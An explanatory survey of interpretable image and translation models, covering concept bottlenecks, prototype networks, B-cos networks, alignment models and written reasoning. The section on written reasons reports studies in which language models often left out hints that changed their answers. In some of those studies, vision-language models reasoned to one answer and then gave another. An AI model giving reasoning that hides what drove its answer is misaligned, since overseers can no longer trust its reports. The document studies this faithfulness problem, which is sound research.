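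These corrections came from the data set's own labels, so the results are for a person who never misjudges a concept. In a knee model with a very small λ, corrections made the grades slightly worse, because the model's scores no longer matched the concepts well.

Bottlenecks can make a network less dependent on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network was wrong 63% of the time and the jointly trained bottleneck model 48%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so it appears on many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it.

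### Scores that mean more than their names

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, gave simple classifiers the concepts that people had marked in each bird photograph. The best classifier named the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while bottleneck models trained on the photographs often exceed 70%. Some of the difference may come from limits in the annotations, since a single online worker annotated each photograph and yes-or-no answers leave out shades of colour. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the models also use information that the concepts don't express.

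Small differences in the scores can pass on such information. If "black body" is 0.95 for one species and 0.91 for another, the second step can use the difference to distinguish them, even if it has nothing to do with how black they are. Researchers call this leakage. A variant called the concept embedding model also keeps a vector for every concept and uses these vectors to choose the label. When the team trained one on the concepts marked in each photograph, it named 67.5% of the species correctly, but a classifier given only its concept scores named 52.2%. So a person reading the scores would miss part of what determined the label.

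To find where the extra information came from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. A classifier using the scores from a standard ResNet-50, which can use most of the picture, named the species correctly 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 43% when each score was limited to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and to 16% with 9 by 9 pixels. Changing the network may have had other effects, but much of the information evidently came from outside the small area where a property such as beak colour is visible.

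Even the scores for small patches were often based on the wrong part of the bird. The usual CUB labels assign the same concepts to every bird of a species, whether or not they are visible, so a network can predict a body concept by recognising the species from its head. These labels disagree with the annotator's judgment of the individual photograph about 18% of the time. With them, the strongest patch was near the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With labels for each photograph, it was near the right place for 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts.

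This weakens the case for correcting concepts by hand. If the score for "red on wing" measures whether the head looks like a red-winged blackbird's, a person who sets it to 1 because the wing is red gives the model information they didn't intend.

Some newer bottlenecks avoid manual annotation by using a language model to suggest the concepts and a model like CLIP to measure how well each one matches the picture. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out that if the step from the picture's vector to concepts and the step from concepts to category are both linear, together they amount to one linear classifier on that vector. With enough concepts, it can be almost any linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. When the team used random strings such as "yeoxs" as concepts, accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories was still above 85%. They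 recommend a nonlinear concept predictor, which stops the two steps from merging. It can't rule out leakage, though, since the networks in the bird audit were nonlinear and still leaked.

### Comparing parts with stored examples

Prototype networks need no list of concepts. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues introduced in 2019. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of vectors, and the next layer compares each vector z with stored vectors p, the prototypes, several for each species:

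similarity = log((‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + ε))

where ‖z − p‖ is the distance between the two and ε is a tiny constant. A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a distance of 1 gives 0.7. The network keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and adds these up with learned weights to score each species. At the end of training, a program replaces every prototype with the nearest vector from a training photograph of the same species, so that a person can look at the matching piece of picture. An explanation might show that the bird's head resembles one stored head and its throat a stored throat.

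Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that the network can treat two pieces of a picture as similar when they don't look similar to people. They searched for pixel changes that would make a prototype match the wrong place, limiting each change to 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. In one example, the network matched a head prototype more strongly to the bird's stomach than it had to the real head. It still classified the species correctly, so a user could not have detected the mismatch from the classification alone.

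Their second experiment used JPEG compression instead of deliberately harmful noise. They saved the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files and trained on these together with uncompressed photographs of the other species. Compressed test photographs of the 100 species then matched the prototypes strongly, while the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same, matched much less well. The similarity evidently depended partly on traces of compression, but the explanation showed only two birds' heads. A hospital that collects scans from several machines could have the same problem, and a doctor would find it harder to spot than a head matched to a stomach. Training on altered pictures made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

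### Networks that reduce to one linear map

B-cos networks have neither named concepts nor stored examples. They change the basic arithmetic so that the whole calculation for one photograph is equivalent to a single set of weights. In Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, a unit with inputs x and weights w replaces the usual weighted sum w · x with

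output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length one and cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights. With B = 2, the input (3, 4) and weights (1, 0), the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point the same way as the input and give the full 5. Training therefore favours weights that resemble the patterns they respond to.

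For a given input, the cosine is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers together gives

f(x) = W(x) x

In a B-cos network, each pixel's contribution is its weight times its value, and the contributions sum exactly to the score. An ordinary ReLU network also reduces to a linear map for each input, apart from constant terms, but its weights tend to look like noise, while B-cos weights often look like the object. Böhle and colleagues encode each colour value r together with 1 − r, so black pixels have a nonzero value. Black tyres can therefore get credit, whereas integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels none.

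To test the maps, the team put nine photographs of different categories into a grid and measured what share of the positive contribution to a label fell on the correct photograph. The share was 90% for a B-cos ResNet-50 and 27% for integrated gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50.

The map describes the calculation exactly but doesn't show what would happen if the picture changed, because W(x) would change too. In the example with weights (1, 0), the output of 1.8 comes entirely from the first input, but removing the second input brings the cosine to 1 and raises the output to 3.

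A single map also does not show what the network recognised at the marked place. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by inserting a sparse autoencoder between B-cos layers, so that the predicted label depends only on the autoencoder's features. The label's score is then an exact sum of feature contributions, and each feature has its own exact map of pixels. For one school bus, a feature for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the score. People still have to decide what each feature means, and they can be wrong even when the sums are exact.

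### Whether readability costs accuracy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions much more. Rudin also argues that a separate explanation of an unreadable model must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would be equal to the model and could replace it. This objection is strong against explanations that imitate the whole model, but weaker against an account of one decision, which can be incomplete without being false.

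The grid project used records with meaningful columns, such as a cable's age, and Rudin limits the strongest version of the claim to such data. For photographs, Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains, and cites prototype networks as evidence that networks can be made partly readable with about the same accuracy. The experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues don't contradict the accuracy figures, but they show that the part of these networks meant to be readable was harder to interpret than it seemed.

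Later results on ImageNet give a mixed answer. The table shows the percentage of photographs that B-cos networks and their ordinary counterparts classified correctly.

| Network | B-cos | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 60.0 | 70.3 |
| Vision transformer, large | 75.1 | 75.8 |

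Böhle and colleagues suggest that the ConvNeXt gap would shrink with more tuning, since other researchers had optimised the training procedure for the ordinary version. Their best network reached 80.2% on ImageNet. The best published scores are around 91%, but they come from much larger models trained on far more data, so the difference doesn't measure how much accuracy a network loses by being readable. This comparison didn't test the design at that level. Engineers may not always have to train from scratch, because *B-cosification* (2024) converts an existing CLIP model by training the new version to reproduce the old one's image vectors.

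Concept bottlenecks have also become more competitive. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds a bottleneck from the features of a sparse autoencoder, repeatedly adding the one that best explains the bottleneck's remaining disagreements with an ordinary classifier. Across six fairly small image collections, the bottleneck used an average of 145 concepts and was only 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the classifier. It used two concepts to reach 90% confidence that one picture showed a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% confidence about a polar bear. However, the bottleneck will copy any shortcut that the ordinary classifier relies on.

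Rudin is often right that interpretable models lose little measured accuracy. But these image models stay accurate partly because a large network still computes the readable step. A person can read how much "red on wing" added to the score, but not how the network's millions of weights produced "red on wing".

### Alignment as a step in translation

In translation, the obvious readable step is word alignment. In 2018 Felix Stahlberg, Danielle Saunders and Bill Byrne trained a transformer to write a series of operations instead of a plain translation. The model goes through the source words in order, and for each one it can write words, set a marker or jump back to an earlier marker. To turn "European Economic Area" into "zone économique européenne", it writes "européenne" for the first word, jumps back to put "économique" in front of it, then jumps back again to put "zone" in front of both.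 The sequence of operations shows which source word each French word belongs to. Translation quality was slightly better than an ordinary transformer's for Japanese–English and Portuguese–English, and within half a BLEU point for Spanish–English.

Weiyue Wang and colleagues replaced attention with an explicit alignment model in the same year. It first gives a probability to each source position and then predicts the next word for that position:

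p(y | x) = Σ_a ∏_t p(a_t | a_<t, y_<t, x) · p(y_t | a_t, y_<t, x)

where a_t is the source position for word t, and the sum runs over all possible alignments. Their system performed about as well as the attention-based systems of the time.

These designs were therefore limited less by their accuracy than by how little an alignment explains. An alignment can link "großer" to "great" without showing that the ending depends on "teacher". A richer readable step would have to express everything that the translation needs to preserve. A list of 112 properties covers much of what is needed to recognize birds, but nobody has a list of concepts that covers the meaning of arbitrary sentences.

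The rise of language models also made the designs less practical. These models learn mostly from ordinary text, which has no alignments, and they translate well in large part because of this general training. A system that had to produce an alignment at every step would need to be trained differently or add the alignment afterwards.

### Reasons written in words

General models can also write out their reasons. A vision-language model might answer "a bicycle, because it has two spoked wheels", and a translation model might say that it chose "großer" because "Lehrer" is masculine. In both cases the answer comes first, so the written reason can't have influenced it. An early system by Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues (2016) also predicted a bird's species first, then gave the prediction to a network that wrote a sentence to justify it.

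If a model writes its reasons before its answer, the answer can depend on them. But the model can still use the picture or the source sentence directly, so it may have given the same answer without them. Researchers can test this by editing the reasons and letting the model continue. If someone changes "two spoked wheels" to "four legs and a tail" and the model still answers "bicycle", the edited part did not affect the answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut language models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks.

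Text that affects the answer may still leave out an important cause. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, though these percentages may not hold for newer models. Sriram Balasubramanian and colleagues ran similar tests on vision-language models the same year. The models mentioned subtle cues in the picture much less often than explicit cues in the text, and some reasoned their way to the right answer and then gave a different one. This is worrying for object recognition, because shortcuts such as a logo or a patch of snow are subtle visual cues.

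### Rewarding reasons that use the right part of the picture

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, try to tie a vision-language model's reasons to the picture during training. Their method first estimates how much each piece of the picture contributed directly to each written word, by following the attention weights and the vectors they multiply. It then traces the route through the reasoning by multiplying two tables of attention weights:

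A(picture → answer) = A(picture → reasoning) × A(reasoning → answer)

If the answer "bicycle" puts a weight of 0.5 on the word "spokes" in the reasoning, and "spokes" puts a weight of 0.4 on the wheel in the picture, the route from the answer to the wheel through "spokes" gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Adding up the routes gives a heat map. The model gets a reward equal to the share of the heat map inside a hand-drawn box around the relevant part of the picture, plus rewards for a correct answer and the right format.

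After a round of training on worked examples, the team trained a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-VL on 8,080 questions in this way. The share inside the box rose from 19% to 30%. Similar training without the map reward reached 25%, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on that reward. On questions about charts, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.2%, but the worked examples alone had brought it to 87.2%. Across nine benchmarks, the map reward added an average of 1.5 points.

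The reward may well teach a model to look at the bicycle instead of the wall, which is useful, but it has two weaknesses as a measure of faithfulness. First, it compares the map with where people think the model should look, so it measures something closer to plausibility. Second, the score is the share of the total flow that falls inside the box, so it may not drop when the answer bypasses the reasoning, as Gong and colleagues expect it to. If the flow through the reasoning fell to a tenth everywhere, that share would stay the same. Editing the reasons and checking whether the answer changes would test faithfulness more directly.

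### Reasoning before translating

Researchers have asked whether written reasoning improves machine translation. In 2024 Eleftheria Briakou and colleagues at Google had a language model work somewhat like a human translator, by researching difficult phrases, drafting, refining and proofreading, and the translations improved. Di Wu, Seth Aycock and Christof Monz re-examined the method in 2025 and found no clear evidence that these steps caused the gains. Simply asking the model to translate the text again worked better. Following the prescribed steps more closely sometimes improved the translation and sometimes made it worse, which suggests that the written steps did influence it.

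Armel Zebaze, Benoît Sagot and Rachel Bawden reached a similar conclusion that year. Reasoning models didn't translate better when they generated reasoning first, and models trained on step-by-step explanations of how to translate did no better than models trained on the translations alone. Intermediate text did help when it contained attempts at the translation.

A draft therefore seems to be a more useful intermediate step than a list of reasons. It is also easier to check, because a bilingual reader can compare it with the source and the final version. The reader can also correct it before the model continues. If the draft has "ein große Lehrer" and the final version has "ein großer Lehrer", the reader can see that the second pass fixed the ending, but not why it did so.
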